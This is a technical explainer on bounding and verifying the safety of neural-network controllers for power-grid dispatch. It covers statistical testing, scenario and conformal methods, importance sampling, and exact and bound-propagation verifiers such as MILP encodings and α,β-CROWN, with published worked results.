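A bound on the failure rate from testing can be too low if real events have a different mix from the tests. In one example, a system has passed 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of event, with only six tests (0.2%) of the rarest kind. If real events have the same mix, the failure rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rarest kind turns out to make up 10.2% of real events, the bound rises to 4%. This is because, with only six tests passed, the 95% bound on the failure rate for that kind of event is 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

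A small number of extra tests can fix this if they target the right cases. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind brings the bound back down to 0.22%, and adding 300 more of every kind keeps it at 0.1% even if the share of any one kind rises by ten percentage points. For a grid, the rare kind might be a demand pattern that a heat wave suddenly makes common.

Independent trials are harder to get for a controller in a feedback loop. Demand at 12:05 is much like demand at 12:00, and each decision affects the next, so a year of five-minute decisions does not provide 105,120 independent trials. GS and colleagues instead treat a whole run as one trial and restart the simulator in a new random state each time. If a run lasts a month, as in the RL2Grid tasks, three million clean trials require 250,000 years of simulated operation.

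### Choosing a margin from samples

Engineers can also use random samples to set a safety margin. Suppose they subtract a margin $s$ from the flow the trained network chooses for the line, and the expensive generator makes up the difference. They run the network on $N$ random demands and choose the smallest $s$ that would have prevented every overload.

This is a simple case of the scenario approach, which replaces a requirement on all conditions with the same requirement on $N$ sampled ones. The designer adjusts $m$ numbers to minimise a cost. If the problem is convex in those numbers, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the resulting design fails in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of conditions, provided that

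$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m\right).$$

A problem is convex, roughly, if a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and has an objective value no higher than the same blend of theirs. The margin is the only adjustable number, so $m = 1$. For a failure rate of at most 0.1% and a one-in-a-million chance $\beta$ that the claim is wrong, the engineers need about 29,600 sampled demands. Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm, but each additional adjustable number adds 2,000. The theorem doesn't cover training the network, because the problem is not convex in the weights.

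Conformal prediction needs fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. The engineers run the network on $n$ random demands and rank the resulting line flows. If the next demand comes from the same source, its flow is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 999 samples, the chance that it exceeds all of them is therefore at most one in 1,000. In general, a margin based on the $k$-th smallest flow, with

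$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

is large enough for the next demand with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The method requires no convexity and works with any network, but the samples and the new demand must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

The probability is an average over all the sets of samples the engineers might have drawn. About one in 20 sets of 999 samples gives a margin so small that it fails in more than 0.3% of demands. The scenario approach needs so many more samples because its guarantee holds, with near certainty, for the particular set drawn. Both guarantees also depend on how often each demand occurs.

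### Between the tests

None of these methods bounds the violation at an untested demand. The controller from the first section overloads the line only between 98 and 100 MW. An engineer who tests every fourth megawatt, starting at 40, tests 96 and 100 and misses the overload. If the band were only 0.01 MW wide, 5,000 random tests would also miss it more than half the time, and passing them all would not limit how large the overload inside the band could be.

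To rule out such a band, engineers need further knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant, which is a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Suppose the line flow changes by at most 2 MW for each megawatt of demand, and the engineers test every half megawatt. Every demand is then within 0.25 MW of a tested one, so if no test shows an overload, any overload between tests is at most 0.5 MW. This takes 161 tests for one consumer whose demand ranges from 40 to 120 MW, and about $10^{33}$ tests for 15 such consumers at the same spacing.

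The constant also has to come from somewhere. An analyst who can read the weights can calculate one, but someone who sees only inputs and outputs knows only the steepest change so far. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, note that methods for proving long-term safety from data typically need such a constant, and that guarantees this strong are generally out of reach without one. They offer a weaker guarantee that covers one step at a time. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

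Their method observes $N$ random transitions, each from a state inside the safe set to the state that follows. It then looks for a barrier function, which is negative outside the safe set and zero or more inside it. After each observed step, the function must keep at least a fixed fraction of its previous value. A step that meets this condition can't leave the safe set, because the function would have to turn negative. The barrier is a polynomial with $m$ adjustable coefficients, so the scenario approach applies. If the method finds a barrier that fits all the observations, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set are ones from which the system stays safe at the next step with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$. The required number of samples is

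$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right).$$

With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both set to 5% and $\delta$ to one in a million, a system with two state variables required 15,053 samples. The method found a barrier for five of nine test systems. For one of the other four, simulation showed that disturbances could push the system out of the safe set.

A guarantee at the 5% level is far too weak for a grid that takes 288 steps a day. The 5% of states it leaves out could also be the ones close to the limits, where a grid that minimises cost spends much of its time. Tightening both figures to 0.1% raises the requirement to about 38 million samples.

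Wu and colleagues argue that the method scales well because the formula doesn't contain the number of state variables. But it does contain $m$, and in their experiments the number of coefficients doubled with each added variable, so a system with seven variables took 114,253 samples. With 30 variables, the same kind of polynomial would need more than 800 billion.

### Searching for rare failures

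Random tests mostly cover ordinary conditions. Falsification instead searches for an input that breaks a requirement. Sitorus and colleagues, for example, trained a reinforcement learning agent to steer other ships so that they provoke a collision with the ship under test. One such failure proves that the system is unsafe, but an unsuccessful search gives no bound on the failure rate.

Importance sampling combines a search with a bound. Engineers test suspicious conditions more often than they occur in reality and weight each result to correct for this. In the two-generator example, they might draw half of their tests from the band between 98 and 100 MW and the other half from the whole range. A failure inside the band counts as 0.049 of a failure, and one outside it counts as two. The weighted average still equals the true failure rate in expectation, and it varies less from sample to sample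 because many more tests hit the band.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure rate was about 0.0137. With one million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary random testing. The gap between ordinary testing's bound and the true rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so matching importance sampling would take very roughly 36 times as many runs. The published figures are too rounded for a better estimate.

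The savings depend on finding the dangerous region first. For the drone, a statistical model learned from earlier runs where failures were likely, though it missed some of them. The bound remained valid because 85% of the samples still came from the normal distribution of conditions, which also kept the largest possible weight $W$ down to 1.18. The upper bound is

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W \ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

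where $\bar Z$ is the weighted average of the failures, $\hat V$ is their sample variance and $1-\beta$ is the confidence.

The last term remains even if no run fails. At 95% confidence and with the same weights, it is about $10/N$, three times the ordinary bound for failure-free trials. The method therefore saves trials when failures occur and the engineers know where to look. With this formula, it does not reduce the three million failure-free trials needed for a bound of one in a million.

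### A proposal for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026) say in *Bounding the Black Box* that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to control risk but don't put a number on acceptable risk. The paper proposes a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate must cover. Then the developer tests the network on random samples, and the network passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the authority's limit. An outside body could repeat the test after every update without seeing the weights.

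The proposal relies on existing tools for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The first tool makes many small random changes to each sampled image and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and estimates the chance of an error from the tail. A second tool averages this chance over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. A dispatch controller outputs power levels rather than categories, so it would need a different score, such as the distance to the nearest limit.

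Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a target from aviation of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, but they report no measurements. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size in advance. Even if the target applied to each image rather than each hour, this would require about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images at 99% confidence. A test that allows no failures would need only 4.6 billion. A fast network could process that many in simulation, but the result would be meaningful only if the simulation matched reality closely enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion.

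Fitting a curve to the scores avoids some of this counting, but the result then depends on the curve's shape far beyond the data. On networks of 300 units, the tool's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations, which is encouraging for common errors but much too coarse to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these limits. If the scores don't follow a normal distribution, even after a mathematical transformation, the tool can't give a valid certificate. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that a test based on it may reject networks that are safe enough. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range, and it lapses if operating conditions change materially. Random sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic region of inputs, in which case the authority would certify an unsafe system.

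## How can a trained network be checked for every input?

Random tests can miss a narrow band of demands in which a controller overloads a power line. An analyst who can read the network's weights can instead write the network as an exact formula and use an optimiser to search for the worst input. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes this as evaluating whole continuous regions instead of discrete points.

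This kind of verification needs a declared input domain and the trained weights, which a vendor of closed software may refuse to share. It also needs equations that link the network's outputs to the limits. A dispatch network outputs generator settings, not line flows, so the analyst has to calculate the flows. This is easy in the DC model because each flow is a fixed weighted sum of the generation and demand at all the buses.

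### A slightly wrong network

Suppose that training on the two-generator grid produces

$$p_1 = d - 0.97\,\max(0,\, d - 59)$$

instead of the exact rule $p_1 = \min(d, 60)$. (The first $d$ also passes through a ReLU unit, but demand is always positive, so that unit simply returns $d$.) The network starts to hold back the cheap generator 1 MW too early, then sends 3% of any further demand down the line. The flow stays within the limit up to a demand of about 92 MW and creeps above it after that. The question is how far above 60 MW it can go for any demand from 40 to 120 MW.

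A network with one input and one bend could be checked by graphing its output, but a dispatch network with 150 ReLU units has up to $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, patterns of units that are on and off, each with its own linear formula. Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete in general (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Fast and Complete*), so no known method is fast on every network. Practical methods avoid examining most of the patterns.

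### An exact encoding

Call the input of the ReLU $z = d - 59$ and its output $r$. As demand runs from 40 to 120 MW, $z$ runs from −19 to 61. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the equation $r = \max(0, z)$ with four linear inequalities and a switch $a$ that must be either 0 or 1:

$$r \ge z, \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad r \le z + 19(1-a), \qquad r \le 61a.$$

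When $a = 0$, the second and fourth inequalities force $r$ to be zero, and the first then requires $z \le 0$. When $a = 1$, the first and third force $r = z$, and the second then requires $z \ge 0$. So every allowed combination of values matches the ReLU.

The search for the worst flow is now a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that everything in it is linear except for the switches:

$$\max\; d - 0.97\,r \quad \text{subject to} \quad 40 \le d \le 120,\;\; z = d - 59,\;\; \text{and the inequalities above.}$$

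If the switch is off, demand and flow are both at most 59 MW. If it is on, the flow is $0.03d + 57.23$, which reaches 60.83 MW at a demand of 120 MW. The worst overload is therefore 0.83 MW, and the solver also returns the demand that causes it. An operator could use a limit of 59.17 MW in the training data, but would have to retrain and check the new network.

The numbers 19 and 61 have to be right. If someone entered 50 instead of 61, the program would silently exclude all demands above 109 MW and return a worst overload of only 0.50 MW. Bounds that are too wide are safe but slow the solver down. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and tighten them only where that could help. A unit whose range doesn't cross zero is always on or always off, so it needs no switch. In one of their tests, on a network that reads handwritten digits, the mean time per image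 rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when they calculated the bounds for all possible images instead of only for small changes to the image being checked.

The same encoding works for a network that labels operating points as secure or insecure. Starting from a given operating point, the optimiser searches for the nearest point with a different label, and every point closer than that must have the same label as the starting point. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine concludes that such a network is "no longer a black box". That is fair for its outputs in the checked region, but the proof doesn't explain why the network produces them.

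### Interval bounds

Passing the two ends of each range through the network bounds a unit with the least computation. Demand between 40 and 120 gives $z$ between −19 and 61, and so $r$ between 0 and 61. The flow $d - 0.97r$ is then at most 120 − 0 = 120 MW and at least 40 − 59.17 = −19.17 MW.

These bounds are valid, since the true flow always lies between 40 and 60.83 MW, but they allow an overload of 60 MW. The upper bound combines a demand of 120 MW in the first term with a demand of at most 59 MW in the second, even though the demand is the same in both terms. In a deep network, the bounds become looser with each layer, because each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the layer before.

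### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of where each quantity came from. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit whose input runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, they are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

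The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until only the network's input is left.

In the example, $r$ has a minus sign in the formula for the flow, so an upper bound on the flow needs the lower line:

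$$p_1 \le d - 0.97\,\alpha\,(d - 59).$$

With a slope of 0, this only limits the flow to at most $d$, which again allows 120 MW. With a slope of 1, the right side becomes $0.03d + 57.23$, which is at most 60.83 MW, the exact answer. The two occurrences of $d$ nearly cancel before any value of $d$ is substituted, and interval bounds miss this cancellation. In the same way, the upper line gives an exact lower bound of 40 MW on the flow, so the network never orders negative output from the cheap generator.

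*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) compares the backward pass to the one that computes gradients in training, and it takes about as long. Each bound holds for the entire domain, so the time doesn't depend on how many demand patterns the domain contains.

### Choosing the slope

Zhang and colleagues set the slope to 1 if the unit's range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here the range extends 61 above zero and 19 below, so the slope is 1.

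This rule considers one unit at a time, and the best line for a single unit may not give the best bound on the output. Xu and colleagues instead tune all the slopes by gradient descent, a technique now called α-CROWN. In the example, the bound is $120 - 59.17\alpha$, so each step raises $\alpha$ until it reaches 1. Stopping halfway, at a slope of 0.5, would give a looser but still valid bound of 90.4 MW.

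### Branch and bound

Sometimes even the best slopes leave a large gap. Suppose the operator wants to know how much more power the network can send down the line than the cheapest allowed plan would. The difference between the two rules is

$$\max(0,\, d - 60) - 0.97\,\max(0,\, d - 59).$$

The difference again has a true maximum of 0.83 MW, at a demand of 120 MW. But one ReLU now has a plus sign, so the bound uses its upper line, $0.75(d - 40)$. At a demand of 60 MW, that line equals 15 while the ReLU is still zero. With the best slope for the other ReLU, about 0.77, the bound is 14.25 MW. If the operator had asked for proof that the difference never exceeds 1 MW, the verifier would have to return "unknown".

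The remedy is to split the domain, here at $d = 59$. Below 59 MW both units are off and the difference is zero. Above 59 MW, $\max(0, d-59)$ is just $d - 59$, and the input of the other unit ranges only from −1 to 60. Its upper line is now $\tfrac{60}{61}(d - 59)$, so the difference is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{60}{61} - 0.97\right)(120 - 59) = 0.83 \text{ MW}.$$

One split reduces the bound from 14.25 MW to the exact value. It also confirms the worst flow of 60.83 MW, since the flow equals demand when demand is below 59 MW and is at most 60.83 MW when demand is higher.

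Branch and bound repeats this process. It sets aside each piece of the domain where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest. It stops when no pieces are left or when it finds an input that breaks the limit.

With many inputs, cutting up the input domain can take far too many pieces, so verifiers often split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. The bound calculation then has to remember what the split implies. In the half where the example's ReLU is off, the flow is simply $d$, and a calculation that still used the full range of demand would return 120 MW. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds the missing information through a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $59 - d$ cannot be negative in this half,

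$$p_1 \le d + \beta\,(59 - d),$$

and with $\beta = 1$ the bound is 59 MW. Earlier methods solved a separate linear program for each piece. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the multiplier makes that unnecessary, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of pieces at once.

Some combinations of splits are impossible. For example, no demand can turn the unit at 59 off and the unit at 60 on. Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier that only propagates bounds may fail to detect these combinations and never reach an answer. Their method calls a linear-program solver when it needs to rule them out.

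### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. CROWN on its own is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, but even a complete verifier returns "unknown" if it hits its time limit.

These are properties of the algorithm, but the software that runs it can have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 tools, which α,β-CROWN won. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Some test problems exist only to catch faulty verifiers. One set consists of logic formulas with known answers, converted into networks, and another has violations placed where the usual search methods have trouble finding them.

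Rounding is harder to deal with. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version and hardware on which they checked reported violations, but they acknowledge that the result can still vary for a case very close to a limit. For the two-generator network, rounding changes the flow by much less than a kilowatt, which hardly matters compared with an overload of 0.83 MW. It would matter for a proof that the flow never exceeds 60 MW if the proof left no margin for error.

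### The first exact results for dispatch

Venzke and colleagues were the first to compute worst cases over an entire input domain for networks that solve the dispatch problem formulated in the first section. They used seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they drew 100,000 demand patterns from this domain and solved them with a conventional optimiser, then used 80% for training and 20% for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and they set 80% of the weights to zero during training to make the later check easier.

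On the test data the networks looked good. For the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in each test case averaged 8.2 MW, on a system with a maximum demand of 4,242 MW. Venzke and colleagues then compared the worst violation among all 100,000 patterns with the worst one that the mixed-integer program found anywhere in the domain. All figures are averages over five networks, in megawatts:

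| Buses | Maximum demand | Generator limits: worst in data | Generator limits: worst in domain | Line limits: worst in data | Line limits: worst in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
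| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation is nearly seven times as large as any in the data and equals almost a quarter of maximum demand. The worst line overload is 33 times as large as any in the data. On the 57-bus grid, by contrast, the proof rules out overloads on all 80 lines for every demand pattern in the domain.

The sampling method probably explains part of the gap. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100%, their total almost always stays between 75% and 85%. A hot evening with every load near its maximum is within the declared domain, but 100,000 random samples will not come close to it.

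The generator whose output is calculated by subtraction had the worst violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and a line connected directly to it had the worst overload in 24.

The check by Venzke and colleagues may not be fully exact. To save time, they removed the switch for any unit that was always on or always off in the 100,000 samples, which was 56.5% of units on average. Such a unit might still change at some other demand, and the program would miss any overload that this caused. Tjeng and colleagues avoid this problem by removing a switch only after bounds have proved that the unit can't change.

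On a laptop, tightening the bounds took an average of 3.4 minutes and finding the worst cases took an average of 1.4 minutes. A solver that runs out of time still gives a valid upper limit on the violation, but not the exact value. Giraud and colleagues note that exact checks like this usually suit only moderately sized networks with linear limits. They also cover a single decision, not a controller that acts repeatedly.

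The same approach can measure how far a network's plan is from the best one, but the optimiser must then also find the best plan for each demand. On the 118-bus grid, a generator setting could be wrong by 266% of the generator's operating range, compared with 35% in the data. The two calculations for this grid, of distance from the best plan and of extra cost, took 25.6 minutes on average. For the two largest grids, the optimiser didn't finish within three hours.

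### The edge of the domain

The worst cases all lay at the boundary of the input domain. The worst overload in the two-generator example also occurs at the highest demand, 120 MW. If the operator used the network only for demands up to 92 MW, the network would never overload the line.

Venzke and colleagues tested this idea on three grids by checking the same networks over a smaller range of inputs. When each load could vary only between 68% and 92% of its maximum, every worst case fell below 20% of its original value. They conclude that an operator can get a better guarantee by training a network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use.

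If eight percentage points are cut from each end, a single load at 93% is enough to put the grid outside the smaller domain. With 99 independent loads, only about one random pattern in $10^{22}$ lies inside it. The alternative is to keep the original domain and train on patterns beyond it, but this is not always possible. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% because above that level there was often no plan that met all the limits, and so no correct answer for the network to learn.

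### Training with the physics

A follow-up tried to reduce the worst case during training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a DC dispatch plan satisfies only if it is the cheapest allowed one. They attach a multiplier to each limit, which is the amount the operator would save if the limit were slightly looser. In the two-generator example, the line's multiplier $\mu$ is 30 when demand is above 60 MW, since another megawatt of capacity would save 30 an hour, and zero when demand is below 60 MW. One of the conditions is

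$$\mu\,(60 - p_1) = 0,$$

which means that either the line is full or extra capacity is worth nothing.

Suppose the network sends 57 MW at a demand of 100 MW and estimates $\mu$ at 30. The left side is then 90 instead of zero, which reveals an error without needing the right answer. The network can therefore learn from unsolved demand patterns, called collocation points. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used 50,000 of them, along with 20,000 solved cases for training and testing. A second network estimated the multipliers during training and was not used afterwards. The training score was a weighted sum of the errors in the generator settings, the errors in the multipliers and the amount by which the KKT conditions were violated.

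They also tried simpler versions that only penalised generator violations, including one whose penalty grew exponentially with the violation. They then computed the worst cases with the same mixed-integer method, again in megawatts:

| Buses | Limits | Plain network | Exponential penalty | KKT conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Generators | 365 | 144 | 133 |
| 39 | Lines | 146 | 87 | 54 |
| 118 | Generators | 572 | 177 | 209 |
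| 118 | Lines | 252 | 114 | 95 |
| 162 | Generators | 1,725 | 672 | 696 |
| 162 | Lines | 1,224 | 657 | 475 |

Both approaches cut the worst violations substantially. For generator limits, the simple penalty did about as well as the full set of conditions, so the extra physics mostly helped with the lines. With it, training took almost three times as long as for a plain network.

On the 118-bus grid, the KKT conditions raised the average generator violation from 0.66 to 3.01 MW but reduced the worst from 572 to 209 MW. A developer who compared the two networks by average violation would have kept the one with the larger worst violation. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the weights in the training score to minimize the worst generator violation, which they could do only because they had a way to compute it. Even the network trained with the KKT conditions can break a generator limit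 by 5% of the grid's maximum demand.

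## Does such checking work on large systems?

The exact checks of DC dispatch networks took minutes, but those networks had only 150 units and the limits were linear. A larger grid usually needs a larger network and has more limits to check. In the full AC problem, the limits also depend on products of voltages and currents. Verifiers can now compute bounds for AC grids with hundreds of buses, but most of these bounds are still too loose for an operator to rely on.

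### Hard in the worst case

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means in part that a correct guess makes the problem easy. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that guessing whether each ReLU is on or off makes the network linear. A linear program can then quickly find an input that breaks the limit, if one exists for that guess, but the number of possible guesses makes verification difficult.

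The other part is that verification is at least as hard as a long list of famous problems, such as 3-SAT. This asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all such units is zero only if every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 would be cheating, so the network also computes $a - \max(0, 2a-1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes both sums zero has solved the 3-SAT problem.

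*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired flaws in earlier proofs that the reachability problem is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete even if every layer has only four units.

None of this proves that verification takes exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, these algorithms need time

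$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

and the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$.

Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds still hold in slightly weaker form under a 1990 assumption called the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Their result also applies to the encoding above, which needs only one unit per clause and two per variable. If the hypothesis is true, no verifier can handle every network of $N$ ReLUs in time $2^{N^{0.99}}$. The new algorithms don't help in practice either. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

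The worst case over all networks is also a poor predictor of how hard a particular network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verifier competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and that four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

### Many limits in one question

Grid operators usually want a plan that still works if any one line fails. With 1,000 lines, that means checking about a million flow limits, since each failure changes the flow on every other line. Doing this one limit at a time would be slow.

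Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, combine the limits into a single question. For each limit, they calculate the room left, which is negative if the plan breaks the limit. The smaller of two numbers is

$$\min(x, y) = x - \max(0,\, x - y),$$

so one extra ReLU can compare two limits. Further layers compare the results until only the smallest number is left, and the verifier has to prove only that this number is never negative. Combining 1,024 limits takes 1,023 extra ReLUs, and the verifier may have to split on those too.

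In the two-generator example, the slightly wrong network sends 60.83 MW down the line at a demand of 120 MW. The room left on the line is −0.83 MW, and the expensive generator is 59.17 MW above its lower limit of zero. The smaller of these two margins is negative, so the combined check fails, as it should.

Standard verifiers also take only a neural network and a range for each input, so they cannot directly include side conditions such as the power balance at each bus. Chevalier and colleagues therefore add these equations to the objective with multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with its splits. They tested the combined limits on DC dispatch networks using α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, which could be more than 100 times as fast as Gurobi, a leading conventional optimiser. The same kind of software can work on the dispatch problem without a neural network. *Fast and Certified Bounding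 of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) uses interval bounds on a graphics processor to bound the solutions of a dispatch problem that includes line failures.

### Products of voltages

In the AC model, the voltage $v$ at a bus and the current $i$ flowing into the grid there each have a real part (r) and an imaginary part (m). The active power, which does useful work, is

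$$p = v^{r} i^{r} + v^{m} i^{m}.$$

A verifier that works with straight lines has to enclose each product between flat surfaces. If $x$ is at least $x^L$ and $y$ is at least $y^L$, then $(x - x^L)(y - y^L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

$$xy \;\ge\; x^L y + y^L x - x^L y^L.$$

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, known as a McCormick relaxation. The largest gap between the product and the enclosure is a quarter of the width of $x$'s range times the width of $y$'s range. If both range from 0.9 to 1.1, the gap is at most 0.01. If the verifier can only bound each variable to a range 10 units wide, the gap can reach 25. Loose bounds on voltages and currents therefore produce much looser bounds on power.

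The problem is worse on short or strong lines, because a small voltage difference drives a large current through them. Giraud and colleagues describe a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu causes a current error of about 50 pu.

Exact solvers struggled with this combination of on-off switches and products. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) quotes an earlier team that could not compute the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. Newer verifiers apply branch and bound to the products as well, splitting at the point that tightens the enclosure most.

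### Two designs for an AC network

Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on power grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. One kind, the *power network*, outputs the active power and voltage of each generator. A conventional power-flow solver calculates the voltages at all the other buses and the flows on the lines. When the solver succeeds, supply matches demand at every bus.

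This solver is iterative, which means it repeats a correction until the equations balance. Bound propagation needs a fixed chain of formulas from the demand to the line flows, and the solver doesn't provide one. The verifier can bound the generator settings that the network outputs, but not the line flows or the voltages elsewhere. A power-flow solver also normally adjusts one generator to balance the grid, and the bound on that generator's original setting doesn't cover the adjustment.

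A *voltage network* outputs the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Currents, line flows and generator outputs then follow from fixed formulas, and the verifier can bound all of them. But the voltage network is larger. For 793 buses it had 750 hidden units and 1,586 outputs, compared with 300 and 176 for the power network. The power implied by its voltages may also differ from the demand at each bus.

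For each grid, Giraud and colleagues generated 55,000 demand patterns, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Loads in these patterns tended to rise and fall together, as they do in reality, but the proofs cover every combination of loads in that range. On 5,000 test patterns, the average cost was within about 4% of a conventional solver's. The power networks were 40 to 140 times as fast as that solver, including the power-flow step. The voltage networks, which skip this step, were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

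### Bounds in the training score

Giraud and colleagues also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on the largest violation that CROWN could not rule out in the input domain. This bound is a formula in the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it during training.

The order of training mattered. The first 50 passes through the data used no such penalty. Then came penalties on voltages and line currents, and from pass 300 onward, on the generators. By then, the voltages and currents had narrower ranges, which made the McCormick enclosures tighter. The size of a voltage or current is also nonlinear, since it involves a square root, so during training the verifier used

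$$\max(|x^r|, |x^m|) + 0.414\,\min(|x^r|, |x^m|),$$

which is never too low and at most about 8% too high. For components of 0.8 and 0.6, the true size is 1 and the formula gives 1.05.

All this added little to the training time of the power networks. For the 793-bus voltage network, training took 28 hours instead of 20.

After training, the team used the full α,β-CROWN verifier to look for the smallest upper bound it could prove on the network's violation. The verifier checks one proposed bound at a time, so they used a binary search. For example, they might first check whether the violation is always below 1 pu. If the verifier proves it, they try 0.5 pu. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try a higher value. The search stopped after 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. The final bound is valid even after a timeout, but it may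 then be far above the true worst case.

### What the bounds mean

The table gives results in per unit for the voltage networks. The last column shows the largest violation for the network with the penalty among the 5,000 test patterns.

| Buses | Quantity | Proved bound, no penalty | Proved bound, with penalty | Largest in tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Voltage | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
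| 57 | Generator power | 68.89 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 118 | Voltage | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 118 | Generator power | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.48 |
| 300 | Voltage | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 300 | Generator power | 171.85 | 17.20 | 3.70 |
| 793 | Voltage | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 793 | Generator power | 3,820 | 4.66 | 0.76 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC networks. "Verification" here means that the verifier computed a bound for each type of limit, not that the network meets the limits.

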